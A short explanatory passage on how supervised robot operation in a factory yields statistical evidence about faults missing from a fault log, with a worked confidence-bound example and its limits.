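Only supervised operation gives direct evidence about unlisted faults. When a stoppage doesn't match anything on the list, the supervisor can record what the robot did before anyone helped it. In the factory with an unseen share of 9%, 200 stoppages would include up to about 18 caused by faults that the log had never recorded. If the robot stopped safely and called someone in all 18, the factory could be 95% confident that it would do so in at least about 85% of similar cases. But somebody would have noticed all 18 faults, so the factory would still know very little about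 faults that neither the robot nor its supervisor detected.
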